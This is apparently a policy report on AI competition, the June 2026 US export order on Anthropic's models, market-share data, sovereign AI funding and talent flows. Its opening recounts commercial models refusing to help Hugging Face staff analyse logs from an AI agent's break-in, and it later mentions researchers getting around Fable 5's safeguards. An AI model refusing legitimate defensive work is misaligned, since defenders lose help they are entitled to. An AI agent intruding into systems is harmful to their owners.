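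Defenders may turn to a foreign model when other models refuse to help them, as happened in July 2026. An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, an American company that runs the main website for sharing AI models. Its staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines.

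The model doesn't include rival developers as actors. If customers turned away by an American company pay a Chinese one, the Chinese company can spend the money on a better model, and everyone will find substitutes faster next time. The model assumes that people always find substitutes at the same rate, so it may underestimate the long-term harm of withholding. But refusing all access could slow rivals down, because they would have no outputs to use for distillation.

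### When a cheap import crowds out local developers

A strong foreign model can also leave local developers with fewer customers. Europe shows the clearest sign of this. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open-weight models on Hugging Face and counted new derivatives, which are versions other people have adapted. In January 2024, 58 per cent of new derivatives were based on European models, mostly from the French company Mistral. By February 2026 the European share had fallen to 4 per cent and the Chinese share had reached 70 per cent.

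Both American and Chinese models displaced European ones. Mistral first lost ground to Llama, an open-weight family from the American company Meta, and Chinese models then overtook Llama. The figures cover only two European developers and measure popularity rather than revenue.

European models lost share in a market that was growing very fast. Let d be the factor by which total use grows, and let w₀ and w₁ be the local developers' share before and after. Their use then changes by:

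d × w₁ / w₀

In the year to March 2026, cumulative downloads of the tracked models grew sixfold. Europe's share fell from about 19 to 8 per cent, but cumulative downloads of European models still grew about 2.5-fold (6 × 8/19). However, the cost of training is rising, and a developer that grows more slowly than its rivals may no longer be able to afford a frontier model.

A cheap foreign model can hurt domestic companies that train models from scratch while helping those that build on existing ones. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen to review documents, which it had previously done with Anthropic's Claude. The American legal software company Harvey built its latest model on Kimi K3. Nolan reports that such switching hadn't yet reduced American businesses' spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. A country with many companies like Harvey could use AI very well without being able to build a frontier model.

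Imported models can also provoke local developers to compete. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines released an open-weight model in the same week as K3, while Nvidia was expanding its own family of open models. These companies had money and chips, but a small developer that faces a free competitor may lose its investors.

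### Which effect should win

| Effect | Strongest when |
|---|---|
| Proof | The product is new and local companies already have most of the skills to build it |
| Substitution | The block is hard to get around and a local product is nearly as good |
| Infrastructure | Lower prices greatly increase use, and the country can get chips and electricity |
| Dependence | Important services rely on a foreign supplier that might cut them off |
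| Crowding out | The import is cheap and freely available, and local developers earn money only from their models |

Protecting the home market can determine whether a foreign release helps local developers or crowds them out. Suppose ChatGPT tripled demand for chatbots in a country where local companies had served everyone. If it took 80 per cent of the market, their sales would fall to 3 × 0.2, or 60 per cent, of their former level. If the government kept ChatGPT out but demand still tripled, their sales would triple. Chinese developers benefited from ChatGPT's proof that people wanted chatbots, while restrictions by both China and OpenAI shielded them from most of the competition.

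Protection can also make companies lazy, because their customers have no one else to buy from. This was less of a problem in China, where many developers were competing. Zhipu gained from OpenAI's absence in 2024, but in 2026 it had to compete with Moonshot in the same protected market. A small country that shut out foreign models might end up with a single national supplier under little pressure to improve.

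Protection also works much better against a closed model than an open-weight one. A government can block a foreign website and refuse to license a foreign service, but it can't easily stop its companies from downloading weights and running them on their own computers. Local developers would still have to compete with a free model, even if its maker could never sell anything in the country.

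## What followed the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its two newest models, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep them from all foreigners. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, this was the first time the United States had applied an export control to an AI model rather than to chips. A Chinese company launched a strong rival model within about a day of the order, so the case tests whether withholding a model sends customers and governments to other suppliers. It is a weak test because the order lasted only 18 days.

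### From launch to withdrawal

- 2 June: President Trump issued an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement under which AI companies could show the government new models up to 30 days before release.
- 9 June: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.
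- 12 June: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. It required a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model, in any country, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.
- 26 June: Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). About 100 organisations regained the model, Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports. Fable 5 stayed off.
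- 30 June: Lutnick withdrew the order, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

American customers lost the models too, although the order didn't cover them, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Lutnick had threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company didn't comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). An analyst at RAND Europe thinks the government may have wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans as well and used export law to do it (Shamir, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026).

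### Why the order was legally new

The Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent "is informed" letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world instead of to particular buyers.

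The order also treated using a model as an export. A customer of a closed model uses it remotely and never receives the weights or the code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that such remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS didn't already have that power. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have controlled model weights, but not the use of a model.

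Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which BIS used the second power to control access for people in every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Withdrawing the order ended the licence requirement without settling that question.

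Four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process the law sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Representative Liccardo (2026)). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A licence application normally goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, so the government can impose a requirement with less review than it needs to grant an exception to it.

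### Was the danger real?

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

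Anthropic complied but objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the concern, and that the weaknesses in question were minor ones that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no leading company could release anything if the government recalled every model with a flaw of this size. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

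Later tests supported part of this. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same software vulnerabilities. Even without Fable 5, then, Chinese intelligence services could have done what the Amazon researchers demonstrated. However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and the tests covered only one report, not everything the model could do.

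The better argument for the order is that if someone had found a way to remove most of Fable 5's safeguards, anyone with an account might have had something close to Mythos 5. The two are the same model underneath, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. No tester had removed most of the safeguards, but officials who had just learned of a smaller failure couldn't be sure that nobody would. Despite its doubts about the law, Mayer Brown thinks public evidence of the models' abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis.

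Defenders of the order can also point to how it ended. In under three weeks Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models and faster warnings about weaknesses. It had worked with the government on testing for almost two years, so it might have agreed to some of this without the order. Kessler said other developers now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary arrangement. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

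The order can't have slowed China much. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, thought one aim was to stop Chinese developers from distilling the models (*Dependence Day*, 2026). But anyone who wanted to distil Fable 5 could try again in July, so the delay was about as long as the shutdown. The order may have slowed Anthropic by a similar amount. For two weeks its foreign employees couldn't legally use its best models without a licence, and Shamir compares a lasting ban of this kind to telling the company to stop developing new models.

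### How politicians and suppliers reacted

European politicians reacted within days. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined the calls for sovereign AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug infrastructure they control (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's commissioner for tech sovereignty, called the shutdown "another wake-up call" (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*).

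In Britain, Al Carns, a member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the central question for national security was "a question of our AI capability". India had been discussing the problem for months. At a summit in New Delhi in February, delegates talked about a coalition of middle powers, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on technology supply chains.

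Some thought Europe had lost little. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe was "better off without these models" because of the security risks, though she also said it couldn't keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off. Shamir expected little economic harm in the short run, since most work didn't need Fable 5 and European companies could still use GPT-5.5 or open-weight models.

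The French council gave earlier examples of the same risk. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after Washington sanctioned him. The council wanted public bodies to favour European suppliers, and it wanted some European computing power to go to frontier research. It warned that data centres in France wouldn't solve the problem, because Washington can order an American company to stop a service wherever its computers are.

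Rival suppliers saw an opportunity. The Chinese company 360 launched a model that its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called "China's version of Mythos", according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website. The same article mentions Fugu, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, but Fugu is a small model that coordinates others, so it could hardly replace Fable 5. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, was clearly referring to the order when it said that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people" (Fortune (2026)).

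### When GLM-5.2 came out

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 became the main example of a Chinese model that gained from the order, so its release date matters. *Quantitative Analysis* gives 16 June and calls this one day after the ban, but the ban began on 12 June. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, explains that Zhipu gave the model to subscribers of its programming service on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. NVIDIA (2026) also dates the weights to 16 June.

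Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June in Washington, which was 5.21 a.m. on 13 June in Beijing. Nobody could have built GLM-5.2 in response, because a model with 753 billion parameters takes months to prepare, train and test. Zhipu probably didn't change its launch plans either. On 13 June it was already promising the weights for the following week, and it had released the previous version in the same two steps in March, according to Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched* (2026). The order may still have brought GLM-5.2 more attention and customers.

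### Did customers move to Chinese models?

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM-5.2 took Anthropic's customers. It bases this on each supplier's share of the text customers sent to models through the marketplace OpenRouter. The four other Chinese suppliers in the table are DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic (%) | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
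|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Zhipu | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Four other Chinese suppliers | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| All five Chinese suppliers | 66.8 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 65.8 |

Zhipu's share grew a lot, but the Chinese suppliers' combined share hardly changed. From the second week to the fourth, the other four Chinese suppliers lost 8.5 percentage points, while Anthropic lost 3.1. The simplest explanation is that many people who already used cheap Chinese models switched to Zhipu's better one. However, these are net changes, so they can't show which customers moved where.

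Anthropic's loss also looks larger because the comparison starts in the week it launched Fable 5. Compared with the week before the launch, its share fell by 1.5 percentage points. Its traffic grew from about 4.6 trillion to 5.6 trillion tokens because the whole market was growing.

The daily figures also suggest that the shutdown did not drive customers to Zhipu. If it had, some of them should have arrived on Monday 15 June, the first working day after the shutdown. But customers sent Zhipu's older model, GLM-5.1, about 50 billion tokens that day, less than its usual 63 billion. Its traffic jumped to 231 billion on 16 June, the day Zhipu published GLM-5.2's weights.

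These figures are rough. GLM-5.1 made up almost 2 per cent of daily traffic in the first week, so Zhipu's share can't have been zero, and its real gain was closer to five points than seven.

### Whether June changed the trend

Published counts gave Chinese models about half of OpenRouter's traffic or more before the order. In February, Gülen's *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (2026) put their share at 61 per cent. An agency's blog put it at over 45 per cent in April (Digital Applied's *Chinese AI Models Q2 2026* (2026)), and a summary of CNBC's reporting put it at over 60 per cent in May (Pixelmind AI's *Chinese Models Now Run 60% of OpenRouter Traffic* (2026)). The figures probably differ because of how the share was counted, not because use fell by a quarter and then recovered. The April figure adds up six companies, and other counts may include more suppliers or only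 the most popular models. The June table counts what customers send but not what the models write back.

American companies' use of Chinese models is the best evidence that something changed after June. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese models received more than 30 per cent of these companies' OpenRouter tokens every week from 8 February to early July, peaking at 46 per cent. The share was 57 per cent in one week of July (Fortune, 2026), and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* gives a similar figure. Some companies may have decided that American models were no longer reliable, although Fable 5 was available again from 1 July. The release of Kimi K3 on 16 July may also have raised the share, and analysts may define an American company differently. The share had already been rising quickly for a year, from 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025.

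Vercel, an American company, runs a similar service, AI Gateway, mainly for finished applications. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, handled 11 per cent of the service's tokens in April and 29 per cent in June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Most of that rise seems to have come before the order. DeepSeek's share alone rose from under 1 per cent to 17 per cent in May (Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026)), then to 22.6 per cent in June.

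GLM-5.2 grew unusually fast on Vercel. In its first full week, the number of customers using it rose about 80-fold and its daily traffic about 27-fold. But any popular new model starts from almost nothing, so these multiples don't show how much of the growth came from the order and how much from the appeal of a good, cheap model.

### Why tokens exaggerate the change

Price can explain much of the growth, even without the export order. A million output tokens cost $50 from Fable 5 but about $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so a dollar buys about 57 times as many tokens from DeepSeek. A customer who moves a small part of its budget to DeepSeek can therefore greatly change the token shares. GLM-5.2's saving is smaller than its price suggests, because it used about 42,000 tokens in a comparison where GPT-5.5 needed 16,000.

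Anthropic received 61 per cent of the money customers spent through Vercel in June and 65 per cent in July, but processed only about 30 per cent of the tokens (Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026)). Total spending rose by 37 per cent in July, so spending on Anthropic's models rose by about 46 per cent (1.37 × 65/61 ≈ 1.46). Spending on open-weight models grew faster, from a much smaller base. Their share rose from under 4 per cent to 8.6 per cent (Charles (2026), *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*).

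OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either. Most are programmers and companies that chose a marketplace because it makes switching easy, whereas many large companies buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider. Nolan reports that only 6.1 per cent of the AI-buying businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp paid for platforms that serve open-weight models in July, up from 4.5 per cent in January. Airbnb, often named as a user of Chinese models, said its AI work ran mainly on American ones (Cheng (2026), in *China's cheap AI flood*).

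Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July despite the shutdown, according to Willison (2026), *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. It might have grown faster without the order. CEPA, a Washington think tank, claims that European and Asian customers now look to "less erratic" suppliers, but so far this describes a worry more than a change in their spending.

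### How much of the sovereign AI money is new

Governments may react more slowly than programmers, but their reaction may last longer. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden leaked American surveillance files in 2013, expects the order to do damage similar to that of the leaks. European distrust lasted long after the United States changed its surveillance rules, and the EU's highest court twice struck down agreements on sending data there. Europe's Galileo navigation satellites are another precedent for paying to duplicate a service that an ally might cut off.

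But the large programmes that people mention alongside the order are mostly older than it.

| Commitment | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates' AI investment | Since early 2024 | About $148 billion |
| EU's InvestAI | 2025 | €200 billion target |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit | Investment began in April 2026 | £500 million |
| EU's Technological Sovereignty Package | 3 June 2026 | €422 billion target, financing unconfirmed |
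| Britain's AI hardware plan | June 2026 | £1.1 billion |
| Mistral's fundraising | In talks by 16 June 2026 | $3.5 billion, private |

The EU package came nine days before the order. It aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, but the European Commission had yet to agree with member states and the European Investment Bank on who would pay. The British hardware plan appeared in the same month as the order but was probably already under way, since governments rarely prepare a national supercomputer budget in a few weeks. Mistral, the French developer, was reportedly negotiating at a valuation of $23.2 billion within four days of the order, so those talks had probably started earlier too, though the order may have helped it get a higher valuation.

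Kerry counts about 135 government-funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries but doesn't attribute them to the order. Woodward and Rogoyski, whose survey of national programmes runs only to mid-2026, don't identify any public budget that began because of the order. It may be too soon to see an effect, because a government that decided in June to spend more might not have a budget until 2027. So far the order has produced speeches and proposals, but its effect on public investment is unknown.

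### What small and middle powers can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries should give up on training frontier models. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and should pass $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, while Isambard-AI, Britain's leading public AI supercomputer, uses about 5 megawatts.

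A country can build an older model for much less than it originally cost, because better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion and a government can spend $100 million. The cost has to fall tenfold, which takes about 3.3 halvings (log₂ 10), or about 27 months. The wait would be somewhat shorter if chips also became cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the closed frontier, so the government would do better to download one of those.

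Woodward and Rogoyski recommend spending on four things instead:

- Computers under national control that can run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.
- Legal authority over the data that models use, and the power to audit them, which costs relatively little.
- Versions of open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs, for less than $10 million each.
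- Staff who can test and operate models, for tens of millions of dollars a year.

They also advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to practise switching to an open-weight model. A cut-off like the one in June would then leave them with a weaker model instead of none. These precautions would make a country safer, but they wouldn't help it build its first frontier model sooner.

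Switching to open-weight models still carries some risk, because Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new ones, and there were reports in July that Washington might restrict access to Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to keep copies of the weights and enough chips to run them. Kimi K3 needs at least 64 chips, which most countries would have to buy from American companies. About 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects in one index already have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

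## How much AI know-how moves with researchers

A government can store a model's weights and buy chips to run it, but it needs experienced people to build the next model. Their skills, like those of the people who built lasers and atomic bombs, are hard to learn from documents.

### AI skills that are hard to write down

Large training runs can go wrong for reasons that even their designers don't understand. When Google researchers trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, its error suddenly jumped on about 20 occasions. *PaLM* (Chowdhery et al., 2022) reports that the team restarted from a copy saved about 100 steps before each jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The same batches caused no jump when the team used them at a different point in training, so bad data alone didn't explain the problem. Other researchers can copy this remedy from the paper, but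 it is harder to learn when to intervene and when to wait.

Keeping thousands of chips working together takes practice too. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. They attributed about 78 per cent of these to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Each chip needs results from others, so one failure can stop them all, and few people have ever had to find a faulty chip in a cluster that large.

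Careful data preparation can make up for a model's much smaller size. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this by removing duplicates and weak material from the data and choosing the rest well.

Choosing which experiments to run is probably the skill closest to what Collins studied in laser laboratories. Yi Tay, who left Google to co-found the start-up Reka, wrote in a 2024 essay that his team couldn't afford to test every choice systematically and relied on intuition from their earlier work. If each test costs $1 million, a team whose ideas work one time in ten spends $10 million per success on average, while a team whose ideas work one time in three spends $3 million. Good judgement therefore saves compute, which makes experienced researchers especially valuable to a country short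 of chips.

Some of this know-how is secret but easy to explain. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without their training code, and made the code open source for only four. A former employee could write down a secret setting in an afternoon, but might need months to teach a colleague judgement. Chinese teams have already learned some of these skills. DeepSeek, for example, reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model while training V3 in 2024.

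### Where leading researchers train and work

The best-known figures come from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, which sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It used the country of each researcher's first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report the results in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

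| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Worked at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Worked at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |

Sheehan and Zhuang then looked up the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had earned their first degree in China and were working in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The sample is small, so the true share who left for China could be from about 5 to 18 per cent, but even a sample this size would have shown a mass return.

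Ten people can still matter a great deal. Two of them founded start-ups and two took senior posts at large technology companies. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, in 2023. However, his best-known American research came out before ChatGPT, so he can't have learned how to build a model like Kimi K3 in the United States. Returnees' knowledge goes out of date quickly. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, someone who left an American developer two years ago last worked with a sixteenth of the effective compute it uses now.

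Stanford HAI's 2026 index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. But the migration data in the chapter measure net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, so the fall does not necessarily mean that fewer researchers are arriving. If 1,000 people arrive and 700 leave, the net flow is 300. If departures then rise to 970 and arrivals stay the same, the net flow drops to 30, a fall of 90 per cent.

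The net flow of leading AI authors and inventors into the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025, a drop of 92 per cent. These figures seem to be monthly averages, which would mean that about 312 more people arrived than left in 2025, compared with about 3,900 in 2022. The index counts 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, so the 2025 gain would have increased their number by only about 0.14 per cent.

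The figures come from the data company Zeki, which tracks 658,000 people in 21 countries, according to the appendix to Stanford HAI's index. China isn't one of the 21, so the data can't show whether people who stayed away from the United States worked in China instead. Zeki also assumes that people are still where they last said they were, but many are slow to update their profiles. Some moves in 2025 may be missing, which would make the latest fall look steeper than it was. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker, Q2 2026* (2026) found that the United States had widened its lead in attracting highly skilled workers of all kinds, so any fall may be limited to AI.

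China also depends less on foreign universities than it used to. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that the number of graduates with AI-relevant degrees was growing faster in China than in the United States, although America still produced a larger share of the top researchers.

### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek names its researchers on its papers, which makes it unusually easy to study. In a June 2026 update to an earlier study, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, looked into the careers of 356 researchers named on seven DeepSeek papers. They found career histories for 271. Of these, 145 (53.5 per cent) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 80 (about 30 per cent) had some link to an American one.

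Most of the American stays were short. The original Hoover Institution study covered 223 DeepSeek authors. Of these, 24 per cent had American ties, and 63 per cent of that group had spent just one year in the country. Only about 9 per cent of all the authors had stayed longer, so DeepSeek didn't need a staff made up mainly of returnees.

Its core team may have relied on them more. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten (32 per cent) are known to have spent their whole careers in China, well below the share among authors as a whole. The 80 people with American ties are also the most cited group. A few experienced people could have taught many of the others, which a count of affiliations would not show. Nor would it show what people learned in China from foreign companies such as Microsoft, which has had a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998.

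Johnston and Zegart think the United States has trouble keeping researchers, partly because 70.3 per cent of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But people who work for DeepSeek are very likely to live in China, so a sample of its authors can't show how many Chinese researchers leave America. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is better for measuring this because it starts with people who were working in the United States.

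### Moves between companies

Chinese companies also hire directly from American frontier developers. In early 2025, ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui, a long-serving Google researcher, to lead AI research. Later that year, Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Nobody seems to have measured whether such hires made the companies' models improve faster.

The largest recent study of AI workers' moves doesn't settle this either. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records to map moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. They identified AI jobs by keywords and drew separate maps for companies based in the United States, Europe and South-East Asia. They left out moves between these markets, and none of the maps covers Chinese companies.

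Within these markets, AI workers increasingly moved to a small share of firms. The top 10 per cent of firms by hiring took 55.8 per cent of the AI workers who changed employers in 2010 and 73 per cent in 2022. Yet in the United States, an average of only 72.6 per cent of the most central firms in the network for AI workers kept their place from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 per cent in the network for other workers.

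Companies that became more central to these flows were also worth more a year later, by about 2.3 per cent for each standard deviation of centrality, after adjusting for the size of their AI workforce. That could be because new employees bring useful know-how, but researchers may also choose companies that are about to do well. If moves within a country spread know-how, they could help explain why several American developers stay close to the frontier. California, where most of them are based, doesn't let employers enforce agreements not to work for a competitor.

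### The lithography engineers

Chipmaking equipment provides a clearer case of people carrying a restricted technology. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine has more than 100,000 components, and the company relies on about 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). Someone who takes a machine apart can measure its components but can't see how the suppliers made them.

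The team that finished the EUV prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025 included former ASML engineers, who had reverse-engineered the company's machines, according to *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, a Reuters story carried by Modern Diplomacy. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* adds that Huawei had tried to recruit ASML staff on a large scale since at least 2020, mainly Chinese employees. Some recruits reportedly work under false names. One is said to be Lin Nan, who used to lead ASML's work on light sources.

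An unnamed source told Reuters that China could not have built its prototype EUV machine without the former ASML engineers. This is one person's opinion, and the team also had parts from ASML machines and strong government backing. Still, China had never been able to buy an EUV machine, so it is hard to see where else it could have got so much practical experience with one.

China's prototype chipmaking machine produced extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light but hadn't made working chips, according to Reuters. Engadget's *China reportedly has a prototype EUV machine built by ex-ASML employees* says China aims to make chips with it in 2028, but others think 2030 is more likely. Low and colleagues expect commercial-scale machines only in the late 2030s. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to large-scale use in 2019. At that pace, counting from 2025, China would need until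 2043. Finishing in the late 2030s would save it roughly five years, and finishing in 2030 would save it 13. Experienced recruits would account for only part of the saving, because China also knows from ASML's success which design works.

Having an actual machine would also help. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, 2026). ASML says that is impossible (TechSpot, *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, 2026).

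China may be moving faster with an older technology, immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography. Low and colleagues expected commercial-scale Chinese machines in the mid-2030s. Less than six weeks after that forecast, The Straits Times (2026), citing a source, reported that a Shanghai company had begun mass production, with deliveries to major chipmakers planned for 2026. If the machines work reliably, ASML's history was a poor guide to how quickly a later entrant can learn.

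### What the ban on American help did

Besides restricting goods, the October 2022 chip rule barred "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States, from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. Within days, American equipment makers began withdrawing engineers from Chinese factories, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there. The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 American citizens among senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Those whose work fell under the rule had to choose between their job and their citizenship.

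The withdrawal probably slowed Chinese factories for a while, because they lost people who knew how to set up and repair the machines. In October 2023 BIS exempted Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, so ASML's American staff no longer needed a licence under this rule. But the rule depends on a person's legal status rather than what they know, so a Chinese citizen who learned the trade at ASML in the Netherlands can take a job in Shenzhen without breaking it.

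Congress is now considering a much broader restriction. According to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), the Senate's version of the MATCH Act would stop ASML from selling new immersion machines to China and from servicing the about 350 in operation there. Chinese chip production would probably suffer at first, but Chinese engineers would have to maintain the machines themselves, which would teach them a good deal about building their own.

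### Policies that move people

Governments also affect who works where through visas, secrecy rules and travel bans. The table gives the most likely effect of each policy.

| Policy | Immediate effect | Country it probably speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| US visa limits | Fewer researchers arrive or stay | China, or whichever country hires them |
| US deemed-export rules | Some foreign staff can't see certain work | None, and they may slow the United States |
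| Chinese recruitment programmes | Experienced researchers return | China |
| Chinese travel restrictions | AI staff stay at home | China at first, but perhaps the United States later |

Since 2018, American officials have imposed or proposed limits on Chinese students. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa renewal delays and prosecutions of Chinese researchers that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt the US government had racially profiled them. Most of the leading AI researchers stayed, so these measures may do more to deter people from coming than to drive out those already there.

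Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, found that American multinationals that couldn't get enough skilled-worker visas employed more people in other countries, especially Canada, India and China. A visa refusal can therefore move know-how to the country the policy is meant to hold back. A well-known historical case is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom American officials accused of communist links and allowed to leave in 1955 for China, where he went on to lead the missile programme.

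Deemed-export rules, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, can also hurt American developers. The June 2026 order kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models for two weeks. Such a ban shuts out fewer engineers than Graylin and Rosenwasser claim. They argue that it excludes most engineers at leading American laboratories because up to 70 per cent of the technical staff are foreign-born, but many foreign-born engineers have become American citizens. The ordinary deemed-export rules affect even fewer people because they also exempt permanent residents.

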